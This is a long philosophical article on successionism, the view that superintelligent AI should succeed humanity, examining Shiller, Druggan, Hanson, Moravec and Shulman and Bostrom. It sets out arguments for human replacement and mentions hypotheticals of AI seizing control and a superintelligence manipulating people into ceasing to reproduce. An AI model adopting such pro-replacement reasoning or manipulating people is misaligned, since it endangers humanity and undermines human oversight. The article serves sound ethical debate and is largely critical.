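# Human survival and superintelligent successors: whether valuing the species can be justified

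## The question and the terms it is argued in

Successionism is the view that artificial minds should succeed humanity, even if humans die out. Its supporters usually mean a superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human ability in virtually every field. Their opponents hold that the survival of the human species matters in a way that rules this out, but they disagree about why. Some base its importance on general moral principles. Others trace it to attachment, such as the love people have for their children, or hold that it needs no further justification.

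An exchange on the social network X in July 2025 shows the disagreement bluntly. Michael Druggan, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had written that humanity could pass the torch to a more intelligent species. Another user answered, "I would prefer my child to live." Druggan replied, "Selfish tbh" (to be honest). He lost his job soon afterwards. TechIssuesToday, a small technology site that relies on Druggan's posts and on a screenshot of the deleted reply, quotes him as saying that the separation came "as a result of things I posted on this account". That explanation is Druggan's own, but it fits Musk's only comment, which the blog PUPUWEB reports as "Philosophical disagreements."

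According to TechIssuesToday, Druggan claimed that creating superintelligence is worth the risk to humanity, because such a mind might have vastly more moral significance than a human being. When another user suggested that he saw extinction as an upside, he denied it and said that in his ideal future humans and superintelligence would coexist. Accepting a risk of extinction differs from hoping for it, so an objection to the hope may not apply to accepting the risk.

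The exchange raises two questions, whether valuing human survival forbids building successors, and whether anyone can derive that value from more basic principles or it is only an attachment that humans happen to have. Answering one does not settle the other. Someone may think that any reasonable being should recognise the value of human survival, and still approve of building successors because the expected gain looks larger. Someone else may concede that their concern for the species is pure attachment, and still refuse to build successors because they think people are entitled to protect what they love. In using the word "selfish", Druggan assumes that such attachments must give way to a large enough gain. The parent assumes in reply that they need not, and neither of them argued the point.

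### How the dispute became public

Technologists were having this argument at least ten years earlier. In July 2015 Larry Page, then chief executive of Google, and Musk quarrelled at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) drew on interviews with more than 80 people, two of whom had been at the party. In its account, Page predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". Speciesism means giving a being's interests more weight because of its species, and critics use the word as an accusation. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, following Walter Isaacson's book, places the quarrel at a party in 2013 instead. Garrison Lovely, in *My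 Cover Story in Jacobin*, writes that Page reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". Musk repeated the story under oath on 28 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he told the jury OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist". That testimony suited his case, in which he accuses OpenAI of betraying a mission to benefit humanity, and the public knows Page's side mainly through Musk, other guests and the writers who interviewed them.

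David A. Price named Page's camp the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a 2025 essay for the Wall Street Journal. Price already knew of two groups, optimists who thought that developers could align AI systems with human interests and "doomers" who wanted a halt. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, describes Price's surprise at meeting people who asked what the fuss was about. They included Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who wants AI developers to aim at a "worthy successor" to humankind. Slashdot's long extracts from the essay, in *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, also quote Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who had heard at AI conferences that having children makes people excessively committed to the human species. Druggan's reply to the parent made much the same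 complaint. Lanier thought that few people believed this but that they held influential positions, an estimate based on dinners and conferences rather than a count. The word "successionism" spread over the same period and into 2026, largely through critics. In his 2025 post *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit predicted that ideologies that present humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable would catch on because they relieve the discomfort of thinking about AI's risks. The Gray Area, a podcast from the news site Vox, introduced successionism to a general audience as a "growing movement".

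The question has become practical because some of the people building advanced AI now think it could end humanity soon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

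### Three outcomes that "successor" covers

A successor is an artificial mind, or a population of them, that takes over the leading role from humanity. At least three quite different outcomes fit that description.

| Outcome | People alive at the time | Later human generations | Who governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | Die early and against their will | None | Artificial minds |
| Voluntary childlessness | Live out their lives | None | Humans, then artificial minds |
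| AI rule | Live on | Continue | Artificial minds |

In a handover, people give governing control to AI systems, humans survive, and the systems serve human interests. An argument for handover does not support outcomes in which AI systems seize control or neglect the people they govern, even though humans survive in those outcomes too.

An argument about one of these outcomes may not hold for the others. The right not to be killed is among the strongest ethical objections to killing, but it does not apply if people choose to have no children and die of old age. The parent on X was also talking about killing. Voluntary childlessness would not cut short any living child's life, although a parent might well mind that their child would belong to the last generation.

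A person who thinks that humans should decide their own affairs objects to AI rule, even when the rulers are kind. They may not object to extinction through voluntary childlessness, since people would govern themselves to the end. Someone who cares above all that human life continues would reverse that ranking and accept AI rule if humans needed it to have descendants.

The arguments for succession are just as limited in scope. If artificial minds would govern more wisely than people do, that is a reason for handover, but not for humans to disappear. If they would have better lives than ours, that is a reason to create them, but it supports doing without humans only if the two cannot share the available space and resources. Sutton's observation that most species eventually go extinct does not favour any of the three, just as nobody thinks killing is permissible because every person eventually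 dies.

The case of voluntary childlessness also depends on whether the choice is really voluntary. Suppose a superintelligence persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and the species dies out over the following 120 years. If the arguments were good and people were free to reject them, people chose this ending. If the system manipulated them by exploiting psychological weaknesses, they did not choose it, even though nobody died early. An outside observer might find it hard to tell which had happened, because a superintelligence would be better at persuasion than anyone checking its work.

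### The ethical terms

Philosophers separate going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the later state in which no humans exist. A similar distinction applies when a village school closes. The closure upsets the pupils who have to move and the teachers who lose their jobs. Whether the village is worse off without a school twenty years later, when those people have settled elsewhere, is a separate question. Killing and voluntary childlessness are very different processes that lead to the same state of being extinct. Anyone who thinks that only the process can be bad will find nothing to regret in a painless and freely chosen end. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, disagreed. He saw no wrong in one person's celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable.

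An impartial reason applies to everyone, whatever their ties to those affected. An agent-relative reason applies to a person because of their own ties or position. When a woman collapses on a station platform, every bystander has an impartial reason to call an ambulance. Her husband also has an agent-relative reason to travel with her to the hospital, so it would be wrong for him to go home once the ambulance has left, though not for a stranger. If the case for human survival rests only on agent-relative reasons, it can guide human beings, but it gives a neutral observer, or an artificial mind with no ties to people, no reason to agree. Such a case need not be selfish, because acting on an agent-relative reason can involve a sacrifice, as when the husband loses a day's pay to go to the hospital.

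Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake, rather than for what it brings about. A bus ticket is worth having for the journey, while an afternoon with an old friend is worth having even if nothing comes of it. This difference affects whether a thing can be replaced without loss. A second ticket is as good as the first, but a more amusing stranger is not obviously as good as the friend. If humanity matters only because it produces science, art and happiness, a successor that produces more of them is an adequate substitute.

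Explanations of value have to stop somewhere, and the basic principles where they stop are called moral axioms. People derive other principles from an axiom but do not derive the axiom from anything else. For example, a parent who tells a small child not to pull the cat's tail can explain that it hurts the cat. If the child asks why that matters, most parents have no deeper principle to offer, but few of them conclude that the rule was groundless. Some defenders of humanity treat its survival as an axiom too. But a racist could say the same about the survival of one race, so these defenders need some way to tell a sound axiom from a prejudice.

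The cat also has moral status, which means that its interests count morally in their own right. Kicking a cat therefore wrongs the cat itself, whereas kicking a parked car wrongs the car's owner. Whether artificial minds could have moral status is one of the main points in dispute, and it affects even the meaning of "human". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include both *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On their usage, such artificial descendants could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction, and two people who both oppose "human extinction" might disagree completely about whether to build them. Page's prediction that people and machines will merge raises the same difficulty, since it is unclear whether merged beings would count as survivors. Using "human extinction"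 more narrowly, to mean the end of *Homo sapiens*, avoids settling the matter by definition.

Two views about how to compare outcomes come up throughout the debate. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, summed over everyone who ever lives. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. A family's decision about another child shows the difference. Suppose that two parents and their two children each have a life worth 10 on some scale of well-being, for a total of 40. A third child would have a life worth 8, and the extra strain would lower each of the others to 9. The total would then be 4 × 9 + 8 = 44, so on the total view the larger family is the better outcome, even though all four existing members are slightly worse off. On the person-affecting view, staying at four cannot be the worse outcome, because it is better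 for the existing members and a child who never exists cannot be worse off.

On the total view, extinction is an enormous loss because it removes the well-being of all the people who would have lived. But the well-being of artificial minds also counts, if they have any, so enough successors with good enough lives could make up for the loss or exceed it, even if the process began with killing. Killing is much harder to justify on the person-affecting view, because it is worse for each person who dies, at least if death harms the one who dies. Voluntary childlessness is easier to justify, because it need not be worse for anyone, provided that the last generation has company and care in old age and does not despair at being the last. So on either view, a world in which people freely stop having children and flourishing artificial minds carry on need not be worse than one in which humanity continues.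 Anyone who still thinks something has gone wrong in that world needs a different objection, such as one based on the final value of humanity or on ties that only humans have.

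## The argument that beings with better lives should replace us

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that if people could stop having children and leave the planet to artificial minds with better lives, they would have a strong moral reason to do so. Shiller also thinks that fear of such minds is partly selfish. He knew that most readers would reject his conclusion, so he invites them to treat the argument as a proof that at least one of its premises is false, and to say which one.

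### From the premises to the conclusion

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they choose, including minds that fall in love or write novels full of self-doubt. Such minds would have to be conscious, and he argues only briefly that artificial minds can be. He also assumes that designers could fairly easily leave out human failings. Evolution shaped people to survive rather than to be happy, so they age, crave things they cannot have, act against their own interests and are cruel to outsiders. He thinks an artificial mind need not inherit any of this and could be wise, affectionate, good-humoured and permanently healthy.

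The moral part of the argument begins with a principle that most people accept. Under the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, people should not raise their own well-being if this lowers the well-being of future generations by far more, even if their choice affects who will belong to those generations. The last clause addresses the non-identity problem. Suppose a government burns fossil fuels without restraint for two centuries. The policy changes where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so different people are eventually born than would have been under a policy of conservation. Most people think the policy is wrong, even though those who inherit the damaged climate cannot say it made them worse off, because they would not exist without it.

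Under Shiller's Future Beneficence Principle, people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, again even if this changes who those future beings are. Shiller defends this less familiar principle by arguing that nobody can consistently accept the Nonmaleficence Principle but reject Future Beneficence.

Shiller finds no relevant difference between a principle that forbids damaging the future and one that requires improving it. He distrusts the distinction between doing harm and allowing a worse outcome, because he suspects that it gets its appeal from the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it, and neither principle mentions intentions. The claim that lowering people's well-being is worse than failing to raise it does not help either, because a choice that settles who will exist does not lower any particular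 person's well-being. It produces one group at one level or a different group at another, so a ban on choosing the lower level is the same as a duty to choose the higher one. Shiller adds that almost every policy with distant effects does some damage along with the good, so if only the damage counted, people could hardly adopt any policy.

Shiller's practical point shows only that benefits to future generations must count for something, which is less than he needs. A person could require a benefit to be three times as large as the harm it offsets and still approve of most sensible policies. His point about identity is stronger, but it has a weakness that he discusses in a footnote. If history had a default course, a person could have a duty not to make it worse without having a duty to make it better. Shiller doubts that anyone can identify such a course when the future depends so heavily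 on people's choices. A critic can reply that people continuing to have children, as they always have, is a very clear default.

Shiller also draws on the principle of procreative beneficence, which the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. It holds that people should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best life. A couple choosing between embryos, for example, should avoid the one with genes for a painful disease. Shiller extends this to the choice between a human child and an artificial one. He thinks the parents should choose the artificial child if it would have the better life, and that it makes no moral difference that the child would be silicon. He concedes that his argument could rest largely on Savulescu's principle. He prefers his own principle because the benefits would recur in every later generation, which makes the reason for replacement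 much stronger.

Humanity would continue, with healthier children, if every couple followed Savulescu's advice about embryos, but it would end if every couple followed Shiller's. Suppose every gardener in a county reasonably replaces an old variety of apple tree with a more productive one, and the old variety disappears. That may be a loss, but no gardener would have noticed it by comparing two trees. Comparing two possible children likewise cannot show whether the end of humanity is a loss, so the parallel with embryo selection supports replacement only for someone who already thinks that humanity's end is not a loss, or that the gain outweighs it.

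The last premise is that resources are finite. The land, energy, raw materials and effort that keep human beings alive could support artificial minds instead. If resources were unlimited, people could create artificial minds and keep humans too. Shiller concludes from his premises that once people can design artificial creatures that have significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis. He finds it about as plausible that people should also end all animal life on Earth, which would free more resources and stop the suffering of wild animals.

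Shiller would not force replacement on people who object, or ask anyone to commit suicide. Humanity would end because people stopped having children, either in one generation or gradually, with each generation having fewer than the last. The change has to be gentle because his principle applies only when living people would lose comparatively little. He thinks the last humans need not despair, since they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. He claims that replacement would be the "good and decent thing" for humanity to do, but leaves open whether it is a duty. People who have natural children may be doing nothing wrong, and a right to reproductive freedom may protect their choice.

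These limits help defend the argument against the objection that it licenses killing, but they also make its conclusion hard to carry out. If one person in a thousand kept having children, today's population of 8 billion would shrink to 8 million, and it could then grow again. Shiller's supporters could only try to persuade those people to stop.

### Ten billion lives at 1 or at 3

Suppose the Earth's resources can support either 10 billion humans, each with a well-being of 1, or 10 billion artificial minds, each with a well-being of 3. The table adds a third possibility, in which the same resources support many more artificial minds with worse lives.

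| Use of the resources | Number of lives | Well-being of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 billion | 1 | 10 billion | 1 |
| Artificial minds | 10 billion | 3 | 30 billion | 3 |
| More artificial minds, with poorer lives | 100 billion | 0.5 | 50 billion | 0.5 |

Replacing the humans with 10 billion artificial minds triples both total and average welfare. One of the argument's strengths is therefore that a person can prefer this future without accepting the total view. The crowded future has the highest total and the lowest average, so it is best on the total view even though each of its inhabitants is worse off than a human. Shiller's thesis does not apply to that future, because he requires the artificial lives to be significantly better than ours.

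The person-affecting view gives a different result, because neither the future humans nor the artificial minds would be worse off if they were never created. Only the effects on people already alive can make one outcome worse than the other. Suppose each of the 8 billion people now living would lose 0.1 by giving up children and grandchildren, or 0.8 billion altogether. Replacement is then the worse outcome, although on the total view a gain of 20 billion outweighs that loss. If the artificial minds were such good company that everyone alive gained 0.1 instead, continuing with humans would be worse.

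This way of avoiding Shiller's argument has an implication that is hard to accept. Suppose all the lives in the first two rows are human, with 10 billion people at 3 if the present generation conserves resources and 10 billion different people at 1 if it wastes them. The numbers and the person-affecting verdict are the same as before, so any small gain to people now alive would favour waste. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) raise the same difficulty in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They think most people would reject a strict person-affecting view because it gives no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations.

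They also mention a milder view that gives benefits to existing people extra weight but not absolute priority. If losses to living people count ten times as much, the 0.8 billion becomes 8 billion, and replacement is still better. If they count thirty times as much, it becomes 24 billion, and replacement is worse. Someone who holds this view therefore cannot reject replacement on principle and has to say how much extra weight the living deserve.

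### Three objections that Shiller answers

Shiller first considers whether human imperfection makes life better. People value what they achieve against obstacles, and a mind that got everything it wanted might be happy but lead a meaningless life. He accepts much of this, but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have exactly the right amount of misery and frustration. Parents do not teach their children to mismanage money so that they will value solvency more later. Designers could also give artificial minds whatever limits were good for them, even a finite lifespan or a weakness for gambling.

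Another objection is that medicine could make replacement unnecessary by improving human beings. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that did not evolve to be repaired. Genes and surroundings interact in complicated ways, and curing one psychological failing might cause another. Even perfected humans would need food and space, which artificial minds could do without.

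Much of this argument is a prediction about resources. Shulman and Bostrom agree that building happy minds may take fewer resources than altering unhappy ones, and they add that radical changes to a person's psychology might destroy what people value about being human. But they also expect technology that would arrive shortly before or after mature machine intelligence to make humans much happier. In the example, raising human lives from 1 to 2.5 would remove three quarters of the advantage of replacement. The rest would depend mostly on efficiency, and asking people to die out because they use too many resources is much less appealing than asking them to die out because their lives go badly.

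The remaining objection is that humans add to the variety of the world. People protect gorillas and blue whales without first asking whether something happier could live in their habitat. Shiller answers that designers could create far more varied minds than ours with the same resources, and that humans have destroyed much natural variety. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. He adds that if the survival of a species does matter, a token number of humans in small communities would be enough.

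That last concession makes the argument for creating happier minds almost entirely compatible with human survival. In the example, setting aside resources for 100 million humans would give a total of 0.1 + 29.7 = 29.8 billion, against 30 billion with no humans, so Shiller's case for extinction rests on a gain of less than one per cent. Keeping so few humans would still mean that nearly all the humans who might have lived would not, so it would satisfy someone who wants the species to survive more than someone who wants it to flourish.

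In all three replies, Shiller treats human value as a quality, such as struggle or variety, that something else could supply. He says he cannot see what else in us could be both valuable and irreplaceable. Naturalness is one candidate, since nobody can manufacture it, but he regards it as an arbitrary choice. He thinks people's attachment to their species is understandable but also a source of bias, like attachment to one's own sex or race. He does not consider whether humanity might be irreplaceable in the way an old friend is.

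### A mind worth 10^100 human beings

Shiller would let everyone alive live out their lives, but Druggan, the xAI engineer, was prepared to accept a risk that they would not. TechIssuesToday quotes a post in which he imagined a future AI with "10^100 times the moral significance of a human". He wrote that trying to stop such a mind from coming into being would be "extremely selfish of me", whatever danger it posed to him and those he loved. He associated himself with Faggella's idea of a worthy successor. A press report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society quotes Faggella describing this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". Faggella's test concerns the quality of the mind, while Druggan's argument also depends on how much more moral significance it would have than a human.

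The usual way to handle such numbers is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and compare the products, which are called expected values. Let each human being have a significance of 1. Suppose that an attempt to build the mind is certain to kill all 8 billion people alive, and that it has a probability *p* of producing a mind with a significance of 10^100. The expected gain is *p* × 10^100 and the loss is 8 × 10^9, so the attempt is worthwhile whenever

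*p* > (8 × 10^9) / 10^100 = 8 × 10^−91.

A fair coin is slightly more likely than that to land heads 299 times in a row. Even if extinction also prevented a trillion trillion later human lives, the threshold would rise only to about 10^−76. On this reasoning, people should accept certain extinction for a chance so small that they would ignore it in any other part of life.

A defender of Druggan can say that this follows from the enormous stakes, but the same reasoning would let anyone control other people by promising a large enough reward. Suppose a stranger on a train promises to create 10^100 happy minds tomorrow in return for your wallet. You are sure he is lying, but you would struggle to show that the chance of his telling the truth is below 10^−90. If you decide by multiplying value by probability, you should therefore hand over the wallet, though few philosophers think you should.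 They call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God's existence.

The calculation also leaves out other possibilities with stakes just as large. A superintelligence might suffer, and if it had 10^100 times our significance, its suffering could matter 10^100 times as much as ours. Or humans who survived and worked carefully for another century might build a mind ten times as significant as one built in a hurry. With these possibilities included, the answer depends on whether one of them has a probability of, say, 10^−90 or 2 × 10^−90, and nobody can tell which. So even someone who accepts the method cannot use it to decide this case. If anything, the chance of doing better later is a reason to keep humans alive, since they can correct their mistakes only if they survive.

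Ignoring very small probabilities creates other difficulties. Suppose a factory's pollution gives each of the world's 8 billion people a one-in-two-million chance of dying. If everyone ignored chances below one in a million, nobody would object, yet the factory would kill about 4,000 people. A sensible rule would look at the combined risk instead, but it would still need a cut-off, and it would treat nearly identical risks just above and below that cut-off completely differently.

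Druggan's defenders have a better answer, which is that their argument does not need tiny probabilities. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a superintelligence would matter as much as 100 billion people, its expected significance equals that of 10 billion people, which is more than everyone alive. A one-in-ten chance is too large to ignore, so this version of the argument no longer resembles the stranger's promise. It depends on whether one mind could matter as much as 100 billion people.

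### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

The idea of a being whose interests outweigh everyone else's began as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about the greatest total well-being. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", which gain far more from any sacrifice than the victims lose. If a monster enjoys eating a person more than that person would have enjoyed the rest of their life, utilitarians seem committed to feeding it. Nozick thought this plainly unacceptable. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as good as the best human life. He pointed out that a large enough population, which is easy to imagine, raises a similar problem.

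Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could make Nozick's thought experiment a practical question. They replace his term "utility monster" with the less insulting "super-beneficiary", for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways in which a digital mind might become one, most of which do not depend on any single theory of what makes a life good.

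Digital minds could copy themselves as quickly as hardware allowed, and each might need very few resources. If the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of digital life for every month of human life. A digital mind might also think thousands or even millions of times as fast as a person, fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.

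Digital minds might also feel more intense pleasure. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce by staying in a fire for a few moments, whereas no single meal or sexual encounter improves those chances nearly as much. Evolution would therefore tend to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, but a designer would not have to copy that imbalance. On theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, a designer could produce well-being even more easily, by creating a mind whose greatest wish is for the universe to contain at least fourteen stars. Many people would deny that such a mind had a good life, but they would then need a theory of well-being that explains why.

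Shulman and Bostrom favour compromises in which both humans and such beings do well, and do not conclude that people should give way. They warn that a naive policy of respecting these beings' interests could be disastrous for humanity. They also consider how a person should act while unsure which moral theory is right. Some ways of handling that uncertainty imply that people should devote everything to super-beneficiaries even if they think this is probably a mistake, because so much would be at stake if it were not. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible to reserve something for existing humans. This would stop an unlikely theory from deciding what people do merely because it assigns the largest values, and it would also limit the force of Druggan's argument.

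Nicholas Agar, another philosopher they discuss, draws the opposite lesson from these possibilities. If beings with overwhelming claims on resources would leave humans with little or nothing, then humans have a reason not to create them. Nozick's thought experiment assumes that the monster already exists, but nobody has yet built a super-beneficiary, so humans can still refuse to. People who believe that good new lives add value to the world will answer that refusing would be a terrible waste. Agar's reason is agent-relative, and it might not persuade an observer who had nothing to lose.

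### Adding up benefits, and the rights of the people who pay

Many philosophers deny that enough small benefits can always outweigh one great loss. If a hospital can either save a patient's life or cure any number of strangers' headaches, they say it should save the patient, because no single stranger has a complaint as serious as hers. They compare claims one at a time instead of adding them up. On this view, the claims of a trillion digital minds that each wanted a little more electricity could not outweigh one person's life.

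Limits on adding up claims work against a large population of minds with modest interests, but not against Nozick's monster. If a single mind would lose more by dying than a human would, comparing claims one at a time would favour the mind. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, criticises Shulman and Bostrom for blurring the difference between one such mind and a large population. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, yet their first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could reproduce quickly. Limits on adding up do not help much against Shiller either. Each of his artificial minds would have a better life than the human it replaced, so he does not set many small gains against one great loss.

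Defenders of adding up also argue that its critics cannot accept it for serious harms but reject it for minor ones. Most people would let one person die to save a thousand people from losing both legs. They would probably let those thousand lose their legs to save a million from each losing a foot. If enough steps like these are right, and the reasoning carries over from each step to the next, some number of headaches outweighs a life. The critics have to find the step that fails, and any choice looks arbitrary. Still, many people are more confident in their judgment about the patient and the headaches than in a long chain of comparisons.

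Another reply appeals to rights. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients who need organs. Nozick thought that rights are constraints on what people may do to one another rather than goods to be maximised. If he is right, nobody may kill 8 billion people to create something better, and a company may not expose them to a serious risk of death without their consent. This is a strong objection to Druggan, who called superintelligence worth a risk that a great many people had not agreed to take.

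His defenders can point out that people impose small risks on strangers whenever they drive, so a ban on imposing any risk without consent would be absurd. They can also say that rights can be overridden when the stakes are high enough. Many believers in rights would allow the surgeon to kill one person to save a million, and an imagined gain of 10^100 would exceed any threshold they set. But drivers impose tiny risks, under rules that protect nearly everyone, and in return most people get to travel. Someone who builds a superintelligence with, for example, a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone offers nothing in return to the people it would kill. Overriding a right is also harder to justify when the aim is to create a being that would otherwise not exist than when it is to prevent a million deaths, since no one suffers if the project stops.

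The appeal to rights leaves Shiller's proposal untouched, unless somebody tries to make the last reluctant parents comply.

### Whether one mind can matter more than another

Druggan's argument requires beings with greater moral significance than ours, and the remaining reply is that there can be none. Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that most philosophers place human beings at the top, often saying that they have "full moral status", which implies that nothing can have more. On this view, moral status resembles the right to vote. People must reach a certain maturity to acquire it, but greater wisdom does not earn them extra votes. A superintelligence that passed the same threshold as a human being would count exactly as much as one.

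According to Shulman and Bostrom, the philosopher Shelly Kagan disagrees. He argues that moral status depends on psychological capacities, that these capacities come in degrees, and that some beings could have more of them than we do. Shulman and Bostrom call such a being a "super-patient". Its interests would count for more than a human's equally strong interests, in the way that many people think a human's pain matters more than an equal pain in a mouse. Humans devised the scale that runs from mice to dogs to humans, so it would be a suspicious coincidence if no being could rank above them.

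If greater mental ability brings greater moral status, as Kagan's side holds, a brilliant person seems to matter more than an ordinary one, and hardly anyone accepts that. A defender could reply that status rises in a few broad steps and that all humans are on the same one, but such a scale doesn't support a figure like 10^100. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a mind that mattered 10^100 times as much as a person would matter as much as a hundred billion billion people for every one of those atoms. Thinking a million times as fast as a human would account for a factor of only 10^6.

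It is not even clear how to compare one being's well-being with another's. Economists often represent a person's preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes, but multiplying all the numbers by a thousand leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. Shulman and Bostrom accept that comparing the strength of preferences across individuals therefore requires a further rule. A rule that counted everyone equally would mostly prevent any mind from dominating through the strength of its desires, but it might also count a thermostat as much as a person. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, the same difficulty applies to the well-being levels of 1 and 3 in the earlier example.

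Shiller needs only the judgement that some lives are much better than others, not exact figures. People make such judgements whenever they hope that a child will be healthy rather than in constant pain. In his argument, each artificial mind counts for exactly as much as a person and has a better life, so he does not need to rank any mind above a human being.

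## The argument that AI systems are our rightful descendants

Shiller's argument depends on the claim that artificial minds would have better lives than ours. Other successionists instead start from the view that artificial minds are humanity's descendants, or the next stage in the development of the universe, and conclude that people should make way for them as parents make way for their children.

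### From mind children to bootloaders

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) gave the idea its best-known form in *Mind Children*. People inherit genes from their parents and culture from everyone who teaches them. Moravec pointed out that a person's genes usually survive in their children and relatives, while much of what they have learned dies with them. Machines could keep that knowledge, so he expected culture to continue in them once it no longer needed human bodies, in what he called a "postbiological" world. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his remark that our genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves".

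Moravec imagined a comfortable transition. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Blair that taxes on automated companies could pay for pensions, and that governments could gradually lower the retirement age to birth. Leithauser's review of Moravec's book, *No Loyalty to DNA*, described a new division in the tree of life, between organic and inorganic beings. But inorganic beings can arise without organic ones dying out, and even if machines inherit our culture, it does not follow that humans should disappear.

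Moravec's heirs included both human minds that had moved into machines and minds that were artificial from the start. Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that this difference now divides Silicon Valley, where many people want digital beings to take over from our species but reject successionism because they hope to become those beings themselves. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) describes a dinner where the host congratulated his guests, who all worked in AI, on belonging to the last generation that would need to think about biological reproduction.

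In a 2017 blog post quoted in The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that humans would be the first species to design their own descendants. He wrote that they could either merge with machines or serve as a "biological bootloader" and fade away. A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October 2026 Musk, who had once quarrelled with Page over this question, posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took him to mean that superintelligence should replace us. That reading fits the metaphor, although Musk did not say what should happen to people afterwards.

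### Hanson's definition of a descendant

The economist Robin Hanson has tried to show that AI systems can be our descendants in a literal sense. His 2026 essay *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* starts from a general account of Darwinian selection. Some things tend to cause similar things in the future, which tend to do the same, and such things spread wherever they can. Hanson calls the later things descendants of the earlier ones. DNA is one way of producing descendants, and imitation is another. If a farmer copies her neighbour's way of storing grain and later teaches it to others, she is the neighbour's descendant in Hanson's sense, whether or not they are related. He argues that this cultural selection has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years.

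Hanson adds that evolved creatures are consistently wary of rivals that live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. AI systems are now absorbing nearly everything they can from human culture, and the amount they can absorb is growing. He therefore classes future AI systems as descendants, towards whom indulgence is the normal attitude.

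Hanson's definition of descendants is broad enough to include the pebbles set moving by a pebble you kick, if they go in the same direction, as well as a computer virus you write and the novels that your own novel inspires. He accepts this, but he thinks some descendants deserve more indulgence than others. The most deserving inherit more of our features, need our support most, do least harm to our other descendants, and are likely to reproduce and spread in a wide range of conditions. He expects advanced AI to do well on all these criteria, unlike the pebbles, which soon stop rolling.

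The condition about harm to other descendants makes it hard to use the essay to support human extinction. Our grandchildren are our descendants on any definition, and AI systems that killed them or left them no room to live would do as much harm to our other descendants as possible. The habit of wariness raises a similar problem. An AI system built in 2060 may be a descendant of people alive today, but it will also be a powerful contemporary of people born in 2050. On Hanson's account, the people born in 2050 would have grounds for wariness as well as indulgence.

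He has a stronger argument about what people expect from their human descendants. People don't expect to control the values of their great-great-grandchildren, or to win a conflict with them. A devout villager from 1500 would find much of modern life appalling, yet few people think the villager's generation should have tried to prevent it. If our biological descendants will also become powerful and strange to us, opponents of succession need to explain why they object only to artificial descendants.

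They can answer that biology has limited how strange people become. The villager and her modern descendants all get hungry, fear death and begin life as helpless infants. The change also took five centuries, so each generation could argue with the next. But these answers depend on similarity and the pace of change, so they would not rule out an artificial mind that resembled us closely and arrived gradually. They might also count against human descendants who redesigned themselves beyond recognition.

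### Whether descent gives anyone a reason

Readers who commented on Hanson's essay mostly objected to the inference that people should care about AIs because the word "descendants" covers them. One wrote that people rarely care about descendants as such, but care about particular humans they know, and about humanity because of the experiences humans share. Another thought that few evolutionary biologists would use the word so broadly, and that even if they did, people who want human grandchildren would not start wanting artificial ones because one word covered both.

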